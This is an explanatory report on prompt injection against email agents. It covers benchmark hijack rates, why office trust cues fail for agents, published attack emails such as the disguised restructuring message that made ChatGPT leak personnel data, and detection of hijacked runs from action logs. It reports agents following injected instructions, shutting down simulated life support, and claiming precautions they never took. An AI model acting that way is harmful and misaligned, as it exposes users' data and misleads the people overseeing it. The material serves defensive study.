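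The published rates count only attacks that were also concealed from the user, so they are lower than the rates at which agents were hijacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the concealment check on the final answer. The more resistant models, including Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. When an agent took the action but its answer failed the check, the user might have noticed something, but only after the agent had acted.

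Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, which a real attacker would have to find out separately. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off any additional filters.

"Upper bound" fairly describes those conditions, but the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and someone with the best attacks would do better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were particularly effective and succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.

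The average also doesn't show how the successful attacks were distributed across scenarios. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

### Newer models

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a harder test from a later round with 28 new scenarios, selecting 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the chances were 0.5% and 5.5%.

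Other developers' models did worse than Anthropic's. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Against the other two versions of GPT-5.6, they succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Anthropic published this comparison, which is a reason for some caution, although it built the test with others. If anything, the conditions seem to have favoured its competitors, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others ran on public services that may have included some.

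Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 programming scenarios using earlier models. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. Under the same conditions, 7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, and at least one succeeded in 23 scenarios. Adding a detector that inspects tool results for injected instructions reduced Opus 5's figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios.

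An attack success rate measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to the rate on another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained programming test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Browser agents have improved especially quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though that result cannot rule out an attack success rate of one or two per cent in similar scenarios.

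Developers' reports are hard to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. It also reported a robustness score, while Anthropic reports the rate of successful attacks. Models also change faster than the tests. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's latest model, and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

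Agents can also run on smaller open-weight models. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine of these in a simulated bank, with 576 combinations of task and attack. The most resistant model followed the injected instruction in 82% of cases, and three models did so every time. Simple defences added to the prompt made little difference, and one slightly increased the rate for the most resistant model. Banking differs from email, but these results are a reason not to assume that the figures for Opus 5 apply to a firm that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its correspondence private.

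### What happens when the attacker tries again

Email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker who fails once can write again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the first Gray Swan competition, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The chance is about 5% with ten attempts and over 99% with a thousand.

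Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. This is unlikely to hold for emails to the same agent, since a model that ignored an instruction on Monday will probably ignore a similar one on Tuesday. We can check this against published results for repeated attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

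| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Reported chance of a success | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan round | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan round | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan round | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, programming | 0.56% | 200 | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) | 67% |
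| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, especially where the attacker had many attempts at a vulnerable model. This is probably because successes are concentrated in certain scenarios. Suppose that one agent in 200 obeys every injected instruction and the others obey none. The average success rate per attempt is 0.5%, but 100 attempts against a single agent still succeed only 0.5% of the time, because they work only if that agent is the vulnerable one. Real agents are somewhere between that extreme and one where each attempt's outcome is independent of the others, so 39% is probably too high for 100 similar emails to one mailbox.

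An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p would rise. Learning is harder outside a contest because nobody reports why an attempt failed. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

An attacker can send the same email to many people. If 10,000 agents read it and the average chance of success is 0.5%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent. Correlation affects how far the actual number is likely to be from 50. If all 10,000 people use the same assistant with the same settings, the email could fail almost everywhere or hijack a large share of the agents.

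## Why do the signs people use to judge trust fail for an agent?

People who handle office mail rely on assumptions they rarely state: a known sender is safe, a message in the inbox belongs there, a plausible business reason is a real one, anyone who claims authority can prove it, and an assistant who notices something odd will ask before acting. A human assistant to Joan Pryce would make all five without thinking, and they would serve him well on most days, but they are much less reliable for her agent.

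The human assistant knows Tom Hale and would be surprised if Tom asked for the client list at midnight. The agent receives Tom's name and email address as text. It could search for his earlier emails and compare them with this one, but only if the model happened to generate that step. The address would also look the same if somebody else had Tom's password.

A letter on a desk has usually passed through a receptionist or a colleague, but an email can reach the inbox without anyone vouching for it. Spam filters mostly check for bulk mail, fraud and malware, not instructions to an agent. A search can then list a stranger's message beside the firm's own documents, as happened with EchoLeak.

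When an email gives a business reason for a request, a human assistant compares it with what he knows about the firm. He would know, for example, that a small surveying firm has no compliance department. The agent can compare the reason only with its general training and its context, part of which the attacker may have written.

The human assistant can check a claim of authority by walking over to Tom's desk or calling a number he already had. None of the agent's five tools can make a phone call, and a reply to a suspicious email may go straight back to the attacker. The agent could ask Joan, though she delegated her mail partly to avoid such questions. Unless a developer has built in an approval step, it will ask her only if the model generates a question instead of the next tool call.

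### What sender authentication proves

Mail services already check where a message comes from, using three standards. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature, which lets the recipient's service detect changes to the signed parts. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the From line, which people see. The domain's owner can also use DMARC to ask other services to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

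Passing authentication shows that the domain in the From line authorised the message, but not who wrote it or whether its contents are true. An attacker can register a domain that resembles the accountant's and pass every check for it, or steal Dilip Rao's password and send mail from his real account. Honest senders can also relay hostile text. If Tom forwards the equipment dealer's offer to Joan, authentication confirms that the email came from Tom's domain, but the dealer wrote most of it.

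Even perfect proof of a sender's identity wouldn't establish what the sender may ask for. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, explains that a source the system designates as trusted may still carry harmful content, and that its authority extends only as far as the user's task and the system's rules allow. Dilip really is Joan's accountant and may ask for September's receipts, but that doesn't entitle him to have her agent send him the client list.

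An agent may not receive the result of these checks. In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark for email agents, each model received an email's sender, subject, body and links, but no authentication result. A developer can use the result in ordinary code, for instance to block mail that fails the checks before it reaches the agent, which is a sensible measure against forged addresses.

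Telling the model that authenticated mail is trustworthy could make matters worse. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simulations in which agents controlling life support received attack messages through a channel that their instructions labelled "trusted", "peer" or "untrusted". Grok 4.7 carried out one of the attacks in all six trusted runs and in none of the six peer runs, although the attack text was identical. GPT-5.6 Luna shut down life support in 16 of 16 trusted runs, 10 of 20 peer runs and 4 of 17 untrusted runs. The samples are small and the setting is far from an office, but the differences are large. If a firm told its agent to trust colleagues' mail, its security would depend on every colleague keeping their password safe.

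### Schneier and Raghavan on context

The best-known account of what agents lack is *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. They ask why a drive-through worker would refuse a customer who orders a burger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. They answer that people weigh three layers of context: what they see and hear (perceptual), who is asking (relational), and what is appropriate in a given role or situation (normative). Any layer can outweigh another. For example, a worker follows the restaurant's rules when a customer is angry, but may break them on a superior's orders.

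People also pause and reconsider when something feels off, which the essay calls an "interruption reflex". Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models lack this reflex and "flatten multiple levels of context into text similarity".

The essay supports these claims with reasoning and anecdotes, not experiments. Some of the anecdotes are weak evidence. A Taco Bell ordering system crashed when someone ordered 18,000 cups of water, which shows poor engineering, not prompt injection. In another story, human defences failed when a man who claimed on the phone to be a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. The essay accepts that people are often fooled. It is less consistent about the future, since it calls prompt injection unsolvable and later says that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible.

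Ye and colleagues provide good support for the claim about flattening. They used classifiers to measure how strongly a model represents a piece of text as the user's, and they placed one fixed command, to leak a file, in 212 templates. Templates that simply stated that the text came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by that measure, so the model's internal representation largely followed an unsupported claim about who was speaking.

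Ye and colleagues also tested text that imitated a model's own reasoning. Absurd justifications, such as permission that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When they kept the argument but removed the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style therefore mattered far more than whether the argument made sense. The researchers could examine the internals of only four models, all far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

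Language models can respond to relationships, but they learn about them from text, which anyone who emails Joan can write. In the life-support simulations, a stated relationship could decide the outcome. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), telling a model about its partner's credentials and experience had little effect, but telling it outright that the partner was senior and deserved more weight had a much clearer effect. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o committed to a view 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, 44% when it attributed the view to the user, and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. The differences were much smaller in five newer models.

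An authoritative tone may also help an attacker, though the evidence is limited. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), injected instructions succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts with authoritative wording and 5 of 20 with neutral wording. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

Normative context is hard to assess from an email alone. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a company's system prompt forbids the agent to share project details with outsiders. The same email can be plain information in one conversation and an implied instruction to share those details in another. Models are supposed to settle such conflicts by following the higher-ranked role. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) builds on earlier findings that models often ignore this ranking but strongly obey social cues such as authority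 or consensus. Zeng examined a model's internals and found that it represented conflicts between developer and user more strongly, but resolved conflicts consistently only when social cues were involved.

### Do agents stop and ask?

The older evidence that models lack a reflex to stop and point out a problem comes from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models with contradictory formatting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and fewer than five. Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 20.3% of responses mentioned the contradiction. All six models date from 2024, and a conflict over length is much less alarming than a request for private data.

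*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on fraud. A simulated con artist used a false identity to try to get money or credentials from an agent over many turns of messages. In half of the tasks, the agent could contact people who would truthfully deny the con artist's story. In others, those contacts were unavailable, or accomplices had taken over the contacts and confirmed the story. Every model checked fewer than 32% of the points it could have verified, and GPT-6 checked only 13.8% in the Chinese version of the test.

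Agents also claimed to have taken precautions when they had not. One wrote that it had already called the police, but had made no such tool call. Over 160 Chinese tasks, the researchers counted 54 such unfounded claims from GPT-6 and 195 from Claude Opus 4.6. Adding safety instructions to the prompt of another model, GLM-5, roughly doubled how often it checked and reduced successful attacks from 62% to 37%, but its unfounded claims rose from 187 to 221. Someone who read only the agent's messages would overestimate its caution. The action log would show that the calls were missing.

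Agents have some of this reflex, and developers can train it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found on its own browser agent. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. According to OpenAI, the agent now recognises this attempt and asks the user what to do, as a good assistant would. However, this is an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

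### Two messages that look like office mail

Two published attack emails show how these cues work in practice. The first, a successful entry in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, posed as a note from a coworker and made the assistant send a harmless confirmation to an outside address.

The second is a message about a company restructuring that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It contained instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research mode to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside server. The text and the user's request match those in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, its account of the Gmail leak mentioned earlier. The user had asked for thorough research on that day's emails about a new employee process, so it made sense for the agent to open a message about personnel.

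| Cue | Colleague's note | Restructuring email | What a careful person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Casual greeting, first name, offer of food and drink as thanks | Friendly opening, reference to a recent meeting | Whether the recipient knows the writer and attended the meeting |
| Earlier agreement | The recipient had supposedly been asked before | The recipient had supposedly raised the matter | Whether an earlier message exists |
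| Pressure | An angry boss | A deadline before a board meeting, and a warning about an incomplete report | Whether the boss or the board is waiting for anything |
| Authority | The boss, indirectly | Repeated claims that the assistant has full permission | Whether the user or the developer gave that permission |
| Destination | A supposed business contact | A server presented as a compliance service | Whether the firm has dealt with it before |
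| Reassurance | None | Claims that the data are public and the site is safe | Where the data came from |

The email doesn't contain most of the answers in the last column. An agent with access to the mailbox could look for the earlier message, but if it found none, the conversation might still have happened in person. Only the row about permission can be settled by a general rule. Permission for Joan's agent has to come from Joan or the agent's developer, so a claim of permission inside an email doesn't count, however official it sounds.

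OpenAI reports that the restructuring email worked in 50% of tests with that one user request, while Radware claims it worked every time in repeated tests. Neither company says how many tests it ran. Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report, so the two figures may refer to different versions. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

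Nobody removed the cues one at a time to test them, so it is unclear how much the office manners contributed to these successes. The offer of beer may have contributed nothing, because it can't reward a language model. Radware's first attempts do suggest that presentation matters, since the agent refused a blunt request to send personal data to an outside address. But it also refused some disguised versions. Radware then found it relatively easy to make the task look legitimate to the model and much harder to get the agent to carry out the suspicious step. The final email therefore succeeded partly because of technical workarounds that would mean nothing to a human reader.

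### Is prompt injection a form of social engineering?

OpenAI argues that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people into giving up information or access, usually by impersonating someone they trust. Early attacks could be as simple as a direct command to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore such commands, attackers began to supply a pretext. The contest results fit this history. Phi-3 followed direct instructions, while GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, was fooled by messages that seemed to fit the user's task.

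If OpenAI is right, it is very difficult to detect these attacks by filtering incoming text. Classifying the restructuring email correctly would require information about whether last week's meeting took place. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. It proposes treating an agent like a customer-service employee. Some customers will inevitably deceive the employee, so the company limits the refunds the employee can grant, and one successful lie does little damage. OpenAI's Safe Url check, which looks for private information on its way to a third party, applies the same idea. OpenAI also predicts, without presenting a test, that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human agent, although such a model may be impractical or too expensive for some uses.

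When OpenAI compared prompt injection to social engineering in an earlier post about its Atlas browser, The Decoder called the comparison misleading. It argued that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which training can help with, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models that only the developer can fix. According to The Decoder, the comparison may shift responsibility to users or make it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

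David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection and agrees with The Decoder that the cause is technical. But his advice is close to OpenAI's, because both would use ordinary software to restrict what a confused model can do. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

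Experiments support parts of both positions. Tan and colleagues tested persuasion alone, without commands to ignore instructions or text that imitates the system. Six agents safely handled every phishing email from public collections, but those collections are mostly from the 2000s and may well be in the models' training data. Tan and colleagues then had a language model write phishing emails and refine them in response to each agent's behaviour. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1, the susceptibility of Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 0.12 with unrefined emails to 0.95 with refined ones, while that of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little.

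Four of nine further agents recognised fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. In one email, a supposed engineer discussed a data migration in convincing detail and then asked for an access token, and Kimi K2.5 complied. The benchmark scored the agents' chosen actions and drafted replies without executing them, so a later safeguard could still have stopped some of the harm.

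Other attacks have no human equivalent. The top teams in the email contest often copied the hidden markers that open a user's turn, which would look like gibberish to an office worker. Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning, which a con artist can't use on a person because no one can plant a thought in a victim's head that the victim mistakes for their own.

The fraud tests by He and colleagues measured the two kinds of attack together, by repeating the same con with injected commands added to the messages. These are the success rates in Chinese:

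| Agent | Social engineering alone | With injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

The researchers conclude that resistance to social engineering and resistance to injection are separate abilities. The third row is especially good evidence, because instructions that almost eliminated one problem left much of the other. Opus 4.6 may have recognized the fraud because of the injected commands. The Decoder is therefore right that prompt injection involves more than deception, but a model that perfectly distinguished commands from data could still believe a false story and act on it.

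### Are people harder to fool?

Schneier and Raghavan call current models "far more gullible than people". Testing this for email would require giving people and agents the same messages and the same access, and nobody seems to have published such a test with current models. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares the 9% to 20% of people who fail phishing simulations with email agents that fail more than 97% of the time. The agents failed that often only with system prompts that the researchers had optimised to make them fail, so the comparison shows how badly a developer can configure an agent and doesn't estimate the usual gap between agents and people.

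Two studies of manipulative web design compared people and agents on the same tasks. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), manipulative designs steered 200 human participants in 31% to 33% of tasks and agents in more than 70%. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people and five agents avoided the manipulation at broadly similar rates. The studies used different websites and designs, and a sample of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Neither study involved email or an attacker seeking private data.

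*DECEPTICON* also found that larger models and those that reasoned more were easier to steer, which is some evidence against OpenAI's forecast. The fraud tests suggest the opposite, since social engineering succeeded least often against GPT-6 among the 11 standard models and most often against the small Qwen3-8B, at 84%. Those tests had no human participants, so they can't show whether GPT-6 already resists social engineering better than Joan's assistant would.

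## Which actions could show that an email agent has been hijacked?

An injected instruction can look like ordinary text in an office email, but obeying it is easier to detect because the agent usually has to do something its user did not ask for. For example, to steal a user's client list, an attacker needs the agent to obtain the list and send it somewhere, and both steps normally leave entries in the action log.

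An agent's actions also show whether an attack worked, while an injected instruction in an email proves only that somebody tried. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, compared the two kinds of evidence in 12,536 synthetic runs of agents handling email, banking, web pages, program code or medical records. They counted the runs whose text contained at least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "per policy" or "forward all", and the runs in which a tool call contained an outside email address.

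| Type of run | Suspicious term in the text | Outside recipient in a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 23.9% | 10.0% |
| Harmless, with alarming content | 97.3% | 9.9% |
| Attacked, but the agent refused | 94.7% | 7.9% |
| Hijacked | 71.0% | 53.7% |

Suspicious wording was more common in runs with alarming content or a refused attack than in hijacked runs. Outside recipients were at least five times as common in hijacked runs as in any other group.

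These percentages are a poor guide to real mailboxes, because a single language model wrote every run. More than a quarter of the injected texts named an address at the same invented domain. For the harmless runs with alarming content, the researchers told the model to keep recipients inside the user's own organisation, which partly explains the 9.9%.

### The shape of a hijacked run

A hijacked run typically starts with normal steps. The agent then reads something that contains an injected instruction, and some or all of its later actions serve the attacker. Pinjari and Saint-Germain labelled all 71,024 steps in their collection this way. In the table below, B is a harmless step, I is the step where the agent read the injected instruction, H is a hijacked step, and a plus sign means "one or more".

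| Pattern | Sequence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack: every later step serves the attacker | B⁺ I H⁺ | 3,136 |
| Partial hijack: the agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | B⁺ I H B⁺ or B⁺ I H H B⁺ | 1,500 |
| Delayed execution: one hijacked step among normal ones | B⁺ I B⁺ H B⁺ | 900 |

The researchers specified these patterns, so the counts do not measure how often real attacks follow each one. In all three, the instruction enters through a tool that reads information, then causes damage mostly through tools that send or change something. Forwarding an email was the second most common hijacked action, after running a command on a computer.

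In one of the banking runs, a user asks the agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the real fee, followed by a fake policy that requires sending customers' details to an outside address for verification. At the next step, the agent adds that address to the account as a payee. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a detector trained on the collection, computes four features from the arguments of each call, which record whether the arguments contain email addresses or web addresses from outside the user's circle. All four are zero at the poisoned lookup, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The features for outside recipients become positive when the agent adds the payee.

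### Joan's morning with a hijacked agent

Suppose the equipment dealer's message to Joan had contained an instruction to send the firm's client list to an address that was neither the dealer's own nor one of her contacts'. If the agent had obeyed, the log would have looked like this:

| Step | Tool call | What came back | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The same as on the clean morning | The same | Nothing |
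| 6 | Read mail: message 4 | The dealer's offer, with the injected instruction | Nothing about the call itself |
| 7 | Read file: client list | Clients' names, addresses and phone numbers | Private data that the task did not need |
| 8 | Send mail: the client list, to an unfamiliar address | Confirmation that the message was sent | Recipient outside the contacts; address found only in message 4; outward action two steps after an untrusted read |
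| 9 | No call | Final answer: a summary and four draft replies | Eight calls in the run instead of six |

Joan receives the same summary and drafts as before, so she has no reason to look at the log. A detector would have to check step 8 before the program runs the call, because nobody can get the client list back once it is sent. A fixed rule against sending mail would also work here, since Joan asked only for drafts. The patterns matter more when she does ask the agent to send mail.

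The table below lists these patterns and three others that do not occur in Joan's log. Every pattern in the table also occurs in harmless runs.

| Pattern | Where the log shows it | A legitimate action that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient outside the known contacts | Recipient argument of send mail | The first reply to a new client |
| Address found only in the message just read | Recipient argument, compared with the request and earlier results | Sending receipts to a bookkeeper whom the accountant names in his email |
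| Private data the task did not need | File name or search terms in a read or search call | Opening the fee schedule to answer a client's question |
| Outward action soon after an untrusted read | Order of the steps, and the sender of each message read | Answering a stranger's enquiry at the user's request |
| Unusual order or number of calls | Sequence of tool names | Catching up on mail after a holiday |
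| New forwarding rule | Name of the settings tool, and the destination in its arguments | Redirecting mail to a colleague during leave |
| Mail deleted or marked read | Tool name and message identifier | Clearing out newsletters |
| Web address carrying private data | Address argument of fetch URL, or a link in the final answer | Opening a booking page whose address includes a customer number |

### Where the data goes

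To flag an unknown recipient, a detector needs a record of whom the user deals with, which the log alone may not provide. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave each synthetic user a short list of contacts. They count an address as outside only if it is not on the list and its domain differs from the user's and every contact's. Under this rule, Joan's agent could write to a new person at Greta Sommer's company without setting off an alarm. But the rule needs an exception for public mail services, because if Joan's brother Owen uses one, every other address on that service would count as known.

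The origin of an address is more specific evidence. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that intercepts each tool call and records the source of every argument. This record shows whether Joan typed an address or it came from an email. With an ordinary log, a detector can search the request and the earlier results for the address. The address used at step 8 appears only in message 4. A first reply to a new correspondent would also use an address found only in an email, but it would be the sender's address. The client list went to a different address, which appeared only in the text of the message. Sending to such an address is less common in harmless mail, although people do ask each other to copy in a bookkeeper.

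An unfamiliar web address is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that looks things up will often visit new sites. Outside web addresses appeared in 22.7% of the hijacked runs in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's collection and 19.8% of the ordinary harmless ones. Private data inside the address is more suspicious, and a detector can find it by comparing the address with text that earlier steps returned. Some harmless links also contain personal details, such as a parcel's reference number. If the data leaves through an image in the agent's answer, as in EchoLeak, the detector needs that answer as well as the tool calls.

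### What the agent opens, and in what order

Joan mentioned neither the fee schedule nor the client list, so a detector that flagged every file the user had not named would flag both, and would raise a false alarm on the morning with no injected instruction. The agent needed the fee schedule to answer Greta's question, but only the injected instruction required the client list. A detector has to interpret the meaning of the messages to distinguish the two cases.

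*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes anomalies of order from anomalies of meaning. In one example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. It normally looks up the symptoms before it recommends a department, so a recommendation without a lookup is an anomaly of order. If it follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the anomaly is one of meaning. Joan's hijacked run is closer to an anomaly of meaning, because reading a file and then sending an email is routine office work, but a sales offer doesn't justify sending anyone the client list.

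This signal will be missing altogether if the attacker wants only the emails that the agent has already read for the summary.

It is hard to decide how long after an agent reads an untrusted email its outward actions should count as suspicious. An opened email stays in the agent's context, so an instruction in it can take effect many steps later. A detector that examined only the next step or two would miss many delayed attacks, but one that examined the whole run would flag nearly every reply to a stranger, because an agent has to read a message before answering it.

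The order of calls varies in harmless runs too. For example, Liu and colleagues note that a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs two departments, and the agent may contact either first. They therefore look for short sequences of calls that stay stable across many runs instead of expecting one fixed order for the whole task.

A detector can also ignore the names of the tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses features such as the length of a run, the variety of tools in it and the share of calls that write or send something. Length is a weak signal for Joan's agent, since a morning with six emails instead of four would also take eight calls, even without an attack. The share of calls that send something is more informative when the request is to summarise and draft, because it should then be zero.

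### Changes to the mailbox

Joan's five tools can't alter her mailbox, but some mail assistants can. A new forwarding rule is especially dangerous because it keeps working after the run ends. The mail server sends out copies of future messages without the agent, so the call that created the rule may be the only evidence in any log. Few everyday tasks require a forwarding rule, and a user who wants one will normally ask for it, so a rule the user didn't request is probably one of the clearer signs of hijacking, though it will be rare.

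Deleting a message or marking it as read can hide an attack, or can be the attack itself, as in the Gray Swan scenario where the user missed a contract deadline. People who break into mailboxes also delete evidence. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who sent phishing emails from an employee's account, answered recipients who asked whether they were genuine, and deleted every trace from the mailbox. But these actions also happen without an attack, because users often ask an assistant to tidy up and some mail services mark a message as read whenever a program opens it. A deletion is more suspicious if the message is the one that preceded an unexpected action, or is a copy of an email the agent sent.

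### Combining several weak signals

Since each pattern has innocent explanations, a detector has to combine them. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal points to a hijack:

LR = P(signal | hijacked run) / P(signal | harmless run)

A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common in both kinds of run, so it provides no evidence. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's percentages give a ratio of about 5.4 for an outside recipient (53.7% divided by 10.0%) but only 1.1 for an outside web address.

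Finding no outside recipient only halves the odds of a hijack, because 46.3% of hijacked runs had none, compared with 90.0% of other runs (a ratio of about 0.5). About one in five hijacked runs had no outside recipient, no outside web address and no suspicious term.

To combine signals, a detector multiplies their ratios by the odds of a hijack before it looked at any of them:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

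Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ratio is 10 for a recipient outside the contacts, 6 for private data the task did not need, and 4 for an outward action soon after reading untrusted content. All three signals together, as in Joan's run, multiply the odds of a hijack by 10 × 6 × 4 = 240. The final odds also depend on the odds before these signals, which are very low if hijacks are rare, so a hijack is not necessarily 240 times as likely as a harmless explanation.

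Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent within each kind of run. Among harmless runs, for example, an outward action after an untrusted read would have to be just as likely with a known recipient as with an unknown one. This is usually false for email, because when Joan's agent has a good reason to write to a stranger, it is usually answering a message the stranger has just sent. The following table, again with invented percentages, shows how much this matters.

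| Signal | Hijacked runs | Harmless runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient outside the contacts | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Outward action soon after an untrusted read | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Both, if independent | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| Both, if most harmless mail to strangers is a reply | 40% | 4% | 10 |

In the last row, four out of five harmless emails to strangers are replies, so the timing adds no evidence beyond what the recipient provides. The combined ratio for all three signals is then 60 instead of 240, even if the third signal is independent of the other two. Dependence can also make the true combined ratio higher than the product of the separate ratios, if harmless runs rarely show two signals together.

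One innocent event can set off several signals at once. Suppose Joan tells her agent to deal with Dilip Rao's request for receipts, and his email asks for them to be sent to a freelance bookkeeper. The agent opens a folder that Joan did not mention and sends its contents to an unknown address that appears only in Dilip's email. In the log, this looks very much like the theft of the client list. A detector trained on whole runs can learn which signals tend to occur together, but it still needs a way to tell these two runs apart.

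### Earlier research on human email

Researchers were looking for unusual email recipients long before language models could send email. In *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, Carvalho and Cohen (2007) studied messages that people had accidentally addressed to the wrong person. They used outlier detection, treating the mistaken recipient as the one who least fits the message.

Researchers took real emails from 20 Enron employees and added one wrong recipient to each, chosen from the sender's address book to imitate an auto-completion error. Their method compared the text with earlier messages to each recipient. It also used data on how often the sender and recipient wrote to each other and which recipients usually appeared together. It identified the wrong recipient in almost 82% of messages, compared with 56% using the text alone and 41% by random guessing.

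Carvalho and Cohen then found two real leaks in the Enron mail, and the method missed both in all 100 attempts. Neither unintended recipient had appeared in the sender's earlier mail, while every wrong recipient in the simulated training leaks had come from the address book. When they included unfamiliar addresses in 20% of the training examples, the method found one of the real leaks in about 90% of attempts and the other in 25%. The second message had 44 recipients, four of them new, and the method could only pick among those four at random. The change also reduced the average success rate on simulated leaks from 81% to 76%.

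An attacker's address will usually be new to the mailbox too, so the failure on real leaks is the more relevant result for agents. The 82% result does not apply to agents because every test message contained a leak, so the method only had to pick the most suspicious recipient, not decide whether there was a leak. A hijacked agent may well write to a single address, in which case there are no other recipients to compare it with.

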